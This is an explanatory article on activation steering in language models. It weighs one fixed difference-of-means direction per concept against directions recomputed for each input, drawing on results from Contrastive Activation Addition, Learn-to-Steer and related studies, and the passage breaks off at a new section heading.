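# Fixed or recomputed: should a steering direction be the same for every input?

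## How a steering direction is computed and applied

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model processes text, software adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the numbers the model computes internally, which changes what the model writes. Researchers have used it to make models less toxic, more truthful, less prone to agree with the user and more likely to refuse harmful requests. Most methods use one vector per behaviour and add it whatever the input, but others compute a new vector from each input.

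The choice between a fixed and a recomputed direction matters most when one behaviour takes several forms. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that should answer safely. The model should decline to help with illegal activities, but it should refer users with medical questions to a doctor. One vector may not be able to produce both responses.

Parekh and colleagues tested two fixed vectors on LLaVA-v1.5, a model that takes images as well as text. They built the first only from prompts about refusing harmful requests, and the second by averaging those prompts with others about referring legal, financial and health questions to a professional. The refusal vector cut an automated score for unsafe answers from 0.276 to 0.089, but the share of legal, financial and health answers that mentioned a professional rose only from 25.0% to 27.6%. The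 mixed vector raised that share to 32.9% but cut the unsafe score only to 0.161. The test set held about 300 queries, and only three of its twelve scenarios count towards the referral figure, so a difference of a few percentage points is only a handful of answers. The difference in the unsafe score is less likely to be due to chance.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors in turn. Each layer brings in information from other tokens, so the vector for an ambiguous word like "bank" comes to reflect the sentence around it (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After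 the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one as the next token, and repeats the process.

An activation is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer and one token position. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, according to *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024). A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 activations, and anyone steering the model has to decide which to read and which to change.

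### From contrast pairs to a direction

The usual starting point is a contrast pair: two versions of an input, one showing the wanted behaviour and one showing its opposite or absence. Call the two versions xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻, and write h(x) for the activation that the model produces for x at a chosen layer and position. The per-input difference is

dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions share, such as their topic, and leaves what separates them. With n contrast pairs, the average of the differences is

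v = (1/n)(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

This is the difference-of-means formula, and v is a fixed direction. To steer, one replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where α (alpha) is the steering strength. A larger α pushes harder, and a negative α pushes towards the opposite behaviour. A recomputed direction goes into the same update, but in place of v stands a vector derived from the input that the model is processing at that moment.

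Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, described Activation Addition, which computes a steering direction from a single pair of short contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the model's activations while it processes the user's prompt. Without steering, a model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In another test, they steered GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, towards weddings. Steering at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

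Using one pair takes little work, but its difference also contains anything else that distinguishes the two prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, addressed this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question ending in two different answer letters, one matching the behaviour and the other its opposite. They read the activations at the answer letter, averaged the differences, and added the result at every token position after the user's prompt. Layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

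They tested seven behaviours. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer that showed corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at a strength of 1 and fell to 0.45 at −1. The sycophancy score changed much less and fell slightly in both cases, from 0.63 to 0.60 when they added the vector and to 0.56 when they subtracted it. Larger strengths degraded the quality of the text, which limits how much raising α can compensate for a weak direction.

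Both methods compute the vector before the user's prompt arrives, so in their original form both use a fixed direction. Vectors computed for each input are older than either method. Turner and colleagues cite 2022 work by Subramani and others, who found vectors for individual sentences by running a new numerical optimisation for each one. Activation Addition showed that a single subtraction can replace that optimisation. The same subtraction gives a recomputed direction if the two prompts come from the current input, which is how prompt-to-steer, the method of Parekh and colleagues, works. Contrastive Activation Addition became the standard way to compute a fixed direction.

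A fixed direction can also be trained instead of computed by averaging. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train the direction and its strength together by gradient descent, then add the scaled direction only at some of the prompt's tokens. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards concepts, this did better than adding a trained vector at every position. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that, in tests on three models, steering success changed substantially with the source of the activations, even though the vector was applied in the same way. The strongest vectors came from positions where the model was about to produce the behaviour. A fixed direction for a concept therefore still depends on the choice of layer, position and prompt format.

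### A worked example

Three entries are enough to show what averaging does, though real activations have thousands. Suppose three contrast pairs for one concept give the differences below. Their average is v = (2, 0, 1).

| Input | Per-input difference | Cosine similarity with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (2, −1, 0) | 0.80 |
| 3 | (2, 0, 3) | 0.87 |

Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The formula is

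cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. For input 1 the sum is 2×2 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 4, and both vectors have length √5, so the cosine is 4/5.

All three differences have 2 as their first entry, so the average does too. In the second entry, the 1 and the −1 cancel, leaving 0. The 3 in the third entry comes from input 3 alone, but it makes the average's third entry 1, which will affect every input. At a strength of 1, the fixed direction moves an activation of (1, 1, 1) to (3, 1, 2), while the difference for input 1 would move it to (3, 2, 1).

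The average is calculated the same way whatever the second and third entries represent, but whether it improves on the individual differences depends on what they represent. If they are accidents of wording, averaging has removed some of the noise, and more pairs would remove the rest. If they encode what the concept requires on that input (declining in one case, referring in another), averaging has removed the useful part.

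The cosines in the table also make the three inputs look more alike than they are, because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. The cosines between the differences themselves are only 0.60 (inputs 1 and 2), 0.50 (1 and 3) and 0.50 (2 and 3). Even three perpendicular vectors of equal length would each have a cosine of 0.58 with their average. The effect shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but a cosine with the average still makes inputs look more alike than a cosine between two inputs does. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares differences with their average in real activations for 36 behaviours. It calls this measure directional agreement and finds that it varies greatly between behaviours.

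*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) also cautions that cosines depend on the scale of each axis, whereas the claim that a concept corresponds to a constant offset does not. Halving the third entry of every vector in the example raises the cosine between inputs 1 and 3 from 0.50 to 0.72, although the concept has not changed.

### What can depend on the input

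Papers on steering use words like "adaptive" and "input-dependent" for three different things: whether to steer at all, how strongly, and in which direction.

Lee and colleagues keep one refusal direction fixed and vary only whether to add it. They extract a second vector, the condition vector, from prompts that do and do not belong to some category, such as harmful requests. When a prompt arrives, they compute the cosine between its activation and the condition vector, and add the refusal direction only if the cosine passes a threshold. This permits rules like "refuse if the input is about hate speech" while leaving harmless prompts unsteered.

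The strength of steering can also vary with the input. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that selects individual entries of an activation and changes each in proportion to its current value. Because each selected entry changes by its own amount, the direction of the total change can differ between inputs.

Neither kind of adjustment solves the opening case. Switching refusal off for the medical question, or applying it more weakly, doesn't move the model towards recommending a doctor. Steering the model towards a referral requires adding a vector that points in a different direction, which can be stored in advance or computed when the question arrives.

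### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input, such as sentiment or grammatical gender, as directions in activation space. The strong version covers all the features a network uses, and the weak version covers only some.

Steering with a fixed direction requires that direction to be the same in every context, a property Braun calls universality. Directions without it, he writes, "would necessitate context-dependent controls". Yao and colleagues make a similar point about the difference-of-means formula, which assumes that going from a concept's absence to its presence should mean adding roughly the same vector each time. If that assumption holds, recomputing the direction for every input mostly adds noise and computation, but if it fails, the average direction may suit few of the inputs used to compute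 it.

A fixed direction seems to suit some features but not others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness and refusal among the features for which researchers have found linear directions. It also lists days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can represent "one day later". Even within one model, GPT-J, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but none between companies and their chief executives. The survey concludes that the hypothesis can be tested only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset, so a single answer for all steering is unlikely.

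The survey also distinguishes between whether a simple linear formula can read a feature from the activations and whether the model uses that representation to produce its output. Steering depends on the model using the representation, and being able to read the feature does not establish that it does.

### Three positions and three disputed points

On one view, a single fixed direction per concept is enough, and the variation between per-input differences is mostly noise that averaging should remove. On the other, that variation carries information about what the concept requires for each input, so the direction should be computed from the input. Intermediate designs store a few directions and select among them, or keep one direction and vary its strength. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, builds a pool of directions for one concept and uses whichever best matches the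 current input's activation.

The positions part over three points:

- **How constant a concept's direction is across contexts.** One can compare per-input differences with one another, or look for the locally best direction, the one that most raises the probability of the concept at a particular activation. These are separate measurements and may disagree. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, took the second route with 50 concepts in four models and found that the best direction varies substantially with context.
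- **Which approach fails on fewer inputs.** A good average can hide what Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, call anti-steerable inputs, on which steering moves the model away from the intended behaviour.
- **What an auditor can check.** A fixed direction exists before anyone uses the model, so an auditor can test it in advance and keep a copy. A recomputed direction does not exist until the input arrives, and the auditor has to examine the procedure that generates it or record each vector as the system produces it.

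## The case for one fixed direction per concept

The case for a fixed direction rests on the claim that the differences computed from individual inputs vary mostly by chance, and that averaging removes the chance variation. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) note the same weakness in a related gradient-based method in *Steering by Influence*, where a single example captures features of its own wording as well as the concept. On this view, a direction computed from one input is an estimate of the fixed direction from a sample of one.

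### The arithmetic of averaging

Write each per-input difference as

dᵢ = v + nᵢ

Here v stands for the concept's true direction, which the average only estimates, and nᵢ is the part that belongs to pair i alone. Suppose that the nᵢ are independent, average to zero and have total variance s² (their mean squared length), and measure lengths so that |v| = 1. Noise spread over thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to v. By Pythagoras, a single difference then has a length of about √(1 + s²), of which 1 lies along v. Averaging n pairs leaves v alone and divides the noise variance by n, so the cosine similarity between the average and v is about

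1/√(1 + s²/n)

If s² = 9, the noise in one pair is typically three times as long as the concept. One pair then has an expected cosine of 0.32 with v, compared with 0.96 for the average of 100 pairs.

| Noise variance s² | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the same rule for a quantity similar to this average, the mean of some fixed concept examples minus the mean of N random ones. The total variance of this difference falls in proportion to 1/N.

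Braun's measurements suggest that 9 is a realistic value for s². For 36 behaviours in Llama 2, he compared the length of single differences with the length of their average. The ratio was about 2 for the behaviours that steered best and more than 4 for those that steered worst. In the model above, this ratio is about √(1 + s²), so s² would range from roughly 3 to more than 15.

This argument depends on nᵢ being noise and not a real difference in which direction works for each input, because the arithmetic is the same either way. With s² = 9, an input's own difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with v, however many pairs are averaged. A defender of fixed directions attributes the low cosine to noise in the single pair, while a critic attributes it to the average being a poor fit for that input.

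### How quickly the average settles

Braun tested how many contrast pairs it takes to get a stable average. For each of the 36 behaviours, he computed a reference direction from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets of each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and compared their averages with the reference. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which raises these cosines. Even if the differences had no common direction, the expected cosine with the full set would be about 0.45 for a subset of 100 pairs (the square root of 100/500) and about 0.55 for a subset of 150. The measured values are far above that, so the differences share a direction. With s² = 15, the overlap raises the expected cosine at 100 pairs from 0.92 to 0.95.

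A stable average direction may not suit every input. Suppose the right direction is (1, 1) for half of all inputs and (1, −1) for the other half. As pairs are added, the average approaches (1, 0) just as fast as if the second entry were random error. More pairs make the estimate of the average more precise, but no more suitable for either half.

Braun found that a direction can be estimated consistently without steering better. When he put an instruction before each question and read the activations before the model answered, directions averaged from only 10 pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the reference direction for most behaviours. Yet they steered no better overall than directions from the other prompt formats he tried. With each of the seven formats, steering moved between 29% and 43% of test inputs the wrong way.

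Convergence carries some information about the concept. Within the standard prompt format, the behaviours whose averages settled fastest also tended to steer best, as one would expect if they were less noisy. But for the same behaviour, the averages from different formats settled on different directions, with cosines between them ranging from 0.07 to 0.86.

### 1,036 directions from paired stories

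In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) applied averaging on a much larger scale. They defined 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety, each by a contrast with a named opposite, such as honesty about one's limits against overclaiming. Two language models wrote 1,000 pairs of stories for each contrast, in five languages and ten genres. For each pair, the model first wrote a shared setup and then one story for each side, so that the characters and situation stayed the same. They averaged the activations over each story's tokens, leaving out the first 50, and subtracted one side's mean from the other's. All two million stories cost about $500.

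A concept's direction depends on its named opposite as well as its own name. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that a direction for "calm", measured against the average of many other emotions, would mostly capture the difference between pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Measuring "calm" against "anxious" captures something more specific. Strictly speaking, they built one fixed direction per contrast rather than one per concept.

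We can also check the noise model against data from Scherbakov and colleagues. Two directions built from separate samples of eight stories per side had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model tested. The expected cosine between two independent averages of n pairs is 1/(1 + s²/n), so these figures imply an s² of about 9 to 12.5. The same s² predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories per side, which matches their measurements.

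The researchers drew the two sides of those samples independently. When they kept each story with its partner, directions from separate halves of 500 pairs agreed at 0.994 to 0.995, which implies an s² of only 2.5 to 3. Matching the stories therefore removed roughly three quarters of the noise variance, so careful pairing can partly substitute for a larger sample.

Scherbakov and colleagues validated the directions in three ways:

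- **Stories from an unseen group.** They built each direction without one language, genre or generating model, then used it to classify the stories left out. The median chance that a story expressing the concept scored above one expressing its opposite was at least 0.993 in every test.
- **Real text.** They searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages for the texts that scored highest on each direction, and had another language model check whether the highlighted words expressed the concept. Every direction had at least one confirmed example in each of three model families, and more than 1,020 had at least 16. This is a lenient test, because it looks only at the top-scoring texts, and about half of those failed the check.
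- **Steering.** They steered each model both towards and away from 1,035 of the concepts on 24 neutral prompts each. A judge model rated how well the answers expressed the target, kept to the prompt and read fluently. On a scale from 0 to 2, the combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27 at each model's best layer and strength.

The steering result is the most relevant to fixed directions, and it covers far more concepts than earlier tests. However, it is an average over prompts, so steering may still fail on particular ones. Steering also reduced the quality of answers. When the researchers steered towards the opposite side of a contrast at the highest strength, 47% of Qwen3-8B's answers were repetitive.

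### Errors that every pair shares

Averaging removes only what varies between pairs, so something of each generating model's way of writing remained in the story directions. Directions built from one generator's texts had a median cosine of about 0.87 with those built from the other's. With 500 pairs on each side, sampling noise alone would have left that median above 0.99. Directions from either generator still classified the other's stories almost perfectly.

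Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, planted an error of this kind. For each of ten concepts, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. They computed each direction as the concept's mean activation minus the mean across all concepts. The steering score was 0.565 with the natural set and 0.306 with the skewed set. The direction from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic, so it mostly represented topic rather than the concept. More examples from the same skewed source would have made it a more precise estimate of the topic direction.

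They then removed the components along which the other concepts varied more than the target did. This raised the score on the skewed data to 0.543 and cut the cosine with the topic to 0.071. A related weakness is that an equal-weight average counts poor examples as much as good ones. Dixon and colleagues address this by giving more weight to the examples that most influence the model's representation of the concept. Both remedies are compatible with a fixed intervention because they are applied before any user's input arrives, but they show that averaging more pairs is not always enough.

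### Directions trained on one example

A direction can also transfer between inputs without averaging. One can train a vector by gradient descent on a single prompt until the model gives a chosen continuation a high or low probability, then add that vector to the model's activations on other prompts. The forum post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, which accompanies a longer paper, describes several such experiments.

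One experiment tested how a small model, Gemma-2-2B-it, recovers from false statements. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer and included an error, such as the claim that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician. Without steering, the model typically wrote "Just kidding!" and gave the correct facts. Vectors trained on one example transferred to new inputs and removed such phrases from all the outputs. A conventional averaged direction did the same. But the model still switched to the correct facts, now without announcing the correction.

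Defenders of fixed directions can cite this as evidence that one vector can work on many inputs even when it was trained on only one. But in the same work, vectors trained on different examples had very low cosine similarities with one another, which makes it harder to claim that a concept has one true direction. In the other case studies, how well a vector worked also depended on the example used to train it.

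Several distinct vectors may produce much the same behaviour, so low cosines alone do not mean that inputs need different directions. Braun's prompt formats, for example, gave directions that differed widely but steered about equally well on average. Anyone arguing that a fixed direction is inadequate therefore has to show that another vector would steer better on some inputs, as well as that the inputs' own differences point in different directions.

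### Practical advantages

A fixed direction adds almost no computation to a request once it has been built. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering at one layer means adding 4,096 numbers to the activation at each token, while the model itself performs billions of multiplications. Panickssery and colleagues built a direction in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two processors. Recomputing a direction from contrast prompts requires the model to process two extra prompts for every request before it can begin a steered answer.

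Contrast prompts also require someone to know the right behaviour for the current input. A contrast pair for truthfulness may consist of a true and a false answer to a question, but anyone who already has the true answer has little need to steer the model towards it. A fixed direction comes from questions with known answers and carries over to questions whose answers are unknown. A model trained to predict directions also needs known answers only during training, but it adds a second model that can make its own mistakes.

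Finally, a fixed direction is a single vector that researchers can publish, so others can test exactly the vector that a deployed system will use. For Llama 3.1 8B, it takes up 16 kilobytes at four bytes per number.

These savings begin only after someone has found a layer and a strength that work, which requires generating and scoring a batch of answers for each candidate setting. But this search happens once per concept and model, while recomputing a direction adds work to every request.

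### When the mean falls between clusters

If the differences for a concept fall into separate groups, their average may resemble none of them. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *MAST*, using four visual tasks: judging spatial relations, counting, distance and depth. They averaged the differences between correct and incorrect answers over all four tasks and added the result to LLaVA-v1.5. Accuracy was 49.7%, slightly below the 50.9% without steering and the 52.3% with a random vector of matched length. Their own method, which combines stored directions according to the input, reached 68.0%. But a trained predictor that produces a new vector for each input reached only 50.5%, so the average's failure does not by itself justify recomputing the direction.

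Chen and colleagues explain the failure by the geometry of the activations, which form clusters with the overall mean in the empty space between them. But one direction can still suit every cluster if they all need the same shift, so clusters are a problem for a fixed direction only if the differences disagree. *MAST* reports average cosines of 0.03 to 0.36 between the differences that represent the clusters within each task. However, each difference comes from one real example, and the noise model, with s² between 3 and 15, predicts cosines of 0.06 to 0.25 between two single differences that share exactly the same v. The gain in accuracy is much better evidence than the cosines.

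*Curveball Steering* (2026) provides more direct evidence of grouping. It computes a separate shift for each activation in a corrigibility dataset and finds that the cosines between these shifts and the average direction cluster around several values instead of one.

A defender of the single-direction view can answer that "answer visual questions correctly" is four concepts and that each should have its own average. This is reasonable, but there has to be a limit on splitting concepts. If every group of inputs that behaves differently counts as a new concept, the claim that one direction per concept is enough becomes true by definition. Wang and colleagues store several directions for one concept and choose among them by cluster, so their method already departs from the single-direction view.

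Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a useful single direction often exists for concepts that seem hard to steer, and that earlier studies missed it by using the same layer and strength for every concept. They searched for the best layer and strength for each of 20 concepts in three models. When they searched only the 15 layers where the differences agreed most, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to reach 95% of the best score found, and that best score barely changed.

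Their data also test the assumption that nᵢ is noise. They applied five pairs of contrasting instructions to each of 100 questions, which gives several differences for each question. If the noise were independent from one difference to the next, two differences from the same question would be no more similar on average than two from different questions. Robertson and colleagues define a concept's granularity as the average cosine between differences from the same question, divided by the average cosine overall. A granularity near 1 fits the noise model. A granularity of 2 would mean that each question contributes a component of its own about as long as v.

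Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46) and took more trials to steer well (0.44), though each correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between concepts. A component shared by all five instruction pairs could also be an accident of the question's wording. But reducing noise, for example by grouping similar instruction pairs before averaging or scaling all differences to the same length, mainly helped concepts with low granularity. For the others, Robertson and colleagues suggest methods that adapt the direction to the context.

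## The case for a new direction for each input

Those who favour recomputing the direction argue that the desired behaviour differs between inputs. For example, the safe answer to one request may be to refuse, and to another, to refer the user to a doctor. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) give a milder example in *Where to Steer*, where positive sentiment might mean praising the acting in a film review and the flavour in a restaurant review. If the directions differ between inputs because the behaviour does, averaging them mixes several behaviours into one vector.

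### Averaging two instructions

Suppose that direction a makes a model refuse and direction b makes it refer the user to a professional. Let both have length 1 and be perpendicular. If three quarters of the contrast pairs concern refusals and the rest concern referrals, the average is

v = 0.75a + 0.25b

The fixed steering direction v has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with a, the direction for refusing, but only 0.32 with b, the direction for referring. On a medical question, adding v therefore pushes the model three times as hard towards refusing as towards referring. Increasing the steering strength α increases both pushes but leaves their ratio unchanged.

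There is also a mathematical reason to expect the direction to change. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, start from an identity that holds at a model's last layer. Write h for the final activation and e(y) for the vector that the model multiplies with h to score the token y. For a wanted token y⁺ and an unwanted token y⁻,

log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻) = h · (e(y⁺) − e(y⁻))

Moving h along e(y⁺) − e(y⁻) raises the left-hand side fastest. This direction is fixed if y⁺ and y⁻ are the same two tokens on every input, but it changes if the wanted words differ between inputs.

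But steering usually happens at a middle layer, and the later layers can turn one general direction, such as "refuse", into whatever words the current request calls for. The identity therefore doesn't rule out a fixed direction at that layer. The disagreement is about whether the model has one general direction for the whole behaviour at that layer, or only separate directions for its different forms.

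### Prompt-to-steer

Parekh and colleagues tested this by building a separate vector for each query. Their method, prompt-to-steer, has four steps:

1. Choose two completions for the query, one showing the behaviour that this query calls for and one showing its opposite.
2. Append each completion to the query and run the model on both texts. The model processes the given words instead of writing its own.
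3. Take the activation at the last token of each text, at layer 15, and subtract the unwanted one from the wanted one. Call the result z.
4. While the model answers the original query, add αz at layer 15 to every token it generates.

There are three types of completion pair, covering harmful activities, legal and financial advice, and health advice. For a harmful request, one completion treats the request as harmful and the other as safe. For a legal, financial or medical question, one completion says the question is best left to a human expert and the other says an AI can handle it.

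The dataset's labels determine which type each query gets. A deployed system has no such labels, so Parekh and colleagues treat prompt-to-steer as an oracle, a reference method that uses information unavailable in practice.

### Learn-to-Steer

Their practical method, Learn-to-Steer, trains a small network to predict z from an activation that the model computes anyway. In the safety test, this is the activation at the last token of the query, at layer 30. The network is

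g(h) = W₂ tanh(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ reduces the 4,096 numbers in h to 100, tanh maps each of these to a value between −1 and 1, and W₂ expands them back to 4,096. Training minimises the squared distance between g(h) and z, along with two similar error terms. For each query, the system computes g(h) once and adds αg(h) at layer 15 to every generated token. It can use layer 30 to steer layer 15 because the model processes the whole query before it generates anything.

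The network has about 820,000 weights and took 10 to 20 seconds to train for the safety test. This excludes computing the training vectors, which requires running the full model on every training query and its completions.

Only 100 numbers pass through the middle of Learn-to-Steer's network, so every vector it produces is a constant plus a weighted sum of the same 100 directions. The network recomputes the weights for each input, but the directions stay fixed after training. The method is therefore more constrained than one that could produce any vector, and closer to choosing from a stored set than one might expect from its name.

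### The safety test

The test used MMSafetyBench, a set of 1,531 queries that each combine an image with text. The text alone is harmless, and the harmful or sensitive activity appears as words at the bottom of the image. Parekh and colleagues used 80% of the queries to build the vectors and train the network, and tested LLaVA-v1.5 on the rest.

The safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe. The unsafe score is the share of answers whose probability was above a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5 and higher. The referral score is the share of answers to legal, financial and health queries that contain a phrase such as "consult a" or "seek advice". Another model rated the quality of each answer from 0 to 9. The steering strength for each method was the largest that kept quality within 10% of the unsteered model's.

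| Method | Unsafe score | Referral score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.276 | 0.250 | 6.92 |
| Random direction | 0.183 | 0.224 | 6.36 |
| Average over all completion types | 0.161 | 0.329 | 6.61 |
| Average from refusal completions only | 0.089 | 0.276 | 6.42 |
| Learn-to-Steer | 0.082 | 0.395 | 6.56 |
| Prompt-to-steer (oracle) | 0.094 | 0.382 | 6.49 |

On harmfulness, a well-chosen fixed direction did about as well as anything else. The refusal average scored 0.089, slightly better than the oracle and slightly worse than Learn-to-Steer. The classifier's probabilities did not differ significantly between Learn-to-Steer and the refusal average (p = 0.75). Even a random direction of similar length produced nearly half of Learn-to-Steer's reduction, so part of the effect comes just from disturbing the model.

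Adapting the direction to each input helps when the model must both avoid unsafe answers and make referrals. Only Learn-to-Steer and the oracle did well on both measures. The refusal average produced few referrals, and the average over all completion types allowed many more unsafe answers than Learn-to-Steer (p < 0.01).

The evidence on referrals is weaker, however. All the referral scores match whole numbers of answers out of 76, about a quarter of the test set. If 76 is the total, Learn-to-Steer produced 30 referrals, the refusal average 21 and the mixed average 25. A simple test that treats the sets of answers as independent gives p ≈ 0.12 for the gap between 30 and 21, so chance could explain it. Counting phrases also misses differences in tone. In the examples Parekh and colleagues show, the refusal average often made the model treat harmless questions as dangerous, while Learn-to-Steer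 kept a neutral tone.

Mixing two instructions may not fully explain why the average over all completion types did so badly on harmful requests. In the simplified calculation above, that average has a cosine of 0.95 with the refusal direction, so it should keep most of the refusal direction's effect. Yet the average's unsafe score of 0.161 was closer to the random direction's score than to the refusal average's. The referral vectors may have been longer than the refusal vectors, which would give them more weight in the average, or the quality limit may have led to weaker steering.

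The test also doesn't show that every input needs its own direction. Parekh and colleagues found that vectors were very similar when built from the same type of completion and dissimilar when built from different types. Storing one average vector for each type and choosing among them might therefore have captured most of the gain, but they did not test this. Vectors built from a single completion pair still formed rough clusters by topic, which helps explain why a network can predict them from the query. On harmful requests, though, using this extra variation brought no measurable benefit.

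Learn-to-Steer also had failures. One answer was safe but described things unrelated to the image. Another, about insurance fraud, briefly discussed how to avoid getting caught before advising against it. The researchers saw such failures with every steering method they tried.

### The hallucination test

Parekh and colleagues also tested whether steering stops LLaVA-v1.5 from reporting objects that aren't in an image. The POPE benchmark asks questions such as "Is there a couch in the image?", and the correct answer is "yes" for half of them. It has three subsets of 3,000 questions, with absent objects chosen at random, from objects common in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The last subset, called adversarial, is the hardest. The table shows accuracy on the held-out fifth of the questions.

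| Subset | No steering | Random direction | Average | Learn-to-Steer | Prompt-to-steer (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.841 | 0.837 | 0.835 | 0.877 | 0.899 |
| Popular | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.883 |
| Adversarial | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.834 |

The average vector lowered accuracy on all three subsets, which is unsurprising given how the researchers built the contrast pairs. The wanted completion begins with the correct answer and the unwanted one with the wrong answer, so the per-input difference points from "no" towards "yes" when the object is present and from "yes" towards "no" when it is absent. With equal numbers of each, these components cancel in the average. The result shows that one vector can't push towards both answers.

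The oracle's score also calls for caution because its completions contain the correct answer, so the vector gives the model information about what to say. Part of the gain comes from that information and would exist regardless of the geometry of the activations. Even so, the oracle reached only 83% on the adversarial subset, so adding the vector often failed to change a wrong answer.

Learn-to-Steer is a fairer test because it doesn't receive the answer. It improved accuracy on all three subsets by 2.2 to 3.6 percentage points, although with roughly 600 questions per subset, the smallest gain is about 13 answers. Any improvement must come from information already in the model's activations, which the network learned to use from labelled examples. But a fixed direction could use the same information. One could train a classifier to predict whether the object is present, then add or subtract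 a single "yes" direction based on its prediction. Parekh and colleagues did not include this comparison, so the gain may come from the trained classifier rather than from computing a new direction for each input.

In another test, where the model described 500 images, Learn-to-Steer cut both measures of hallucinated objects by about one percentage point, and a judge model chose the steered description 64% of the time. The test did not include a fixed direction for comparison. A trained predictor doesn't always help. In Chen and colleagues' visual tasks, steering with one did slightly worse than no steering.

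### Recomputing without knowing the answer

Contrast prompts can work without anyone knowing the right behaviour for the input. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to get speech-processing models to reason step by step. They ran the model twice on each spoken question, with and without a short cue to reason in steps. They took the difference between the activations at the end of the two prompts and added it to the model's activations while it answered. This method recomputes the direction for every input and needs no labels.

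They compared it with two fixed directions, each an average over the same 100 mathematics problems. One used spoken versions and the other the written text. They tested four models on four sets of spoken questions. The figures below are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to giving the model the cue alone.

| Model | Recomputed | Fixed, from speech | Fixed, from text |
|---|---|---|---|
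| Voxtral | +4.3 | +3.1 | +2.1 |
| Phi4-mm | +1.4 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.1 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | +1.9 | +0.4 | +4.4 |
| Average | +1.9 | +1.4 | +2.5 |

Recomputing was best on only one model, and the fixed direction from text had the largest average gain. If the argument about mixed instructions is right, recomputing should help little here, because the instruction is the same for every question. Together with the harmfulness result, this supports the claim that recomputing is most promising when what the model should do changes between inputs, which is narrower than the general case against fixed directions.

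The recomputed direction was also harder to use. On Voxtral, its accuracy peaked at a low strength and fell quickly as the strength increased, while the fixed directions worked over a wider range. Ieong and colleagues suggest that large strengths over-amplify whatever is specific to the input. The noise model also predicts this drop, because α multiplies the noise in a single difference along with the concept. The extra runs also take more compute, though less than generating extra answers would, because the model only has to process the prompts.

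### Scaling the input's own activations

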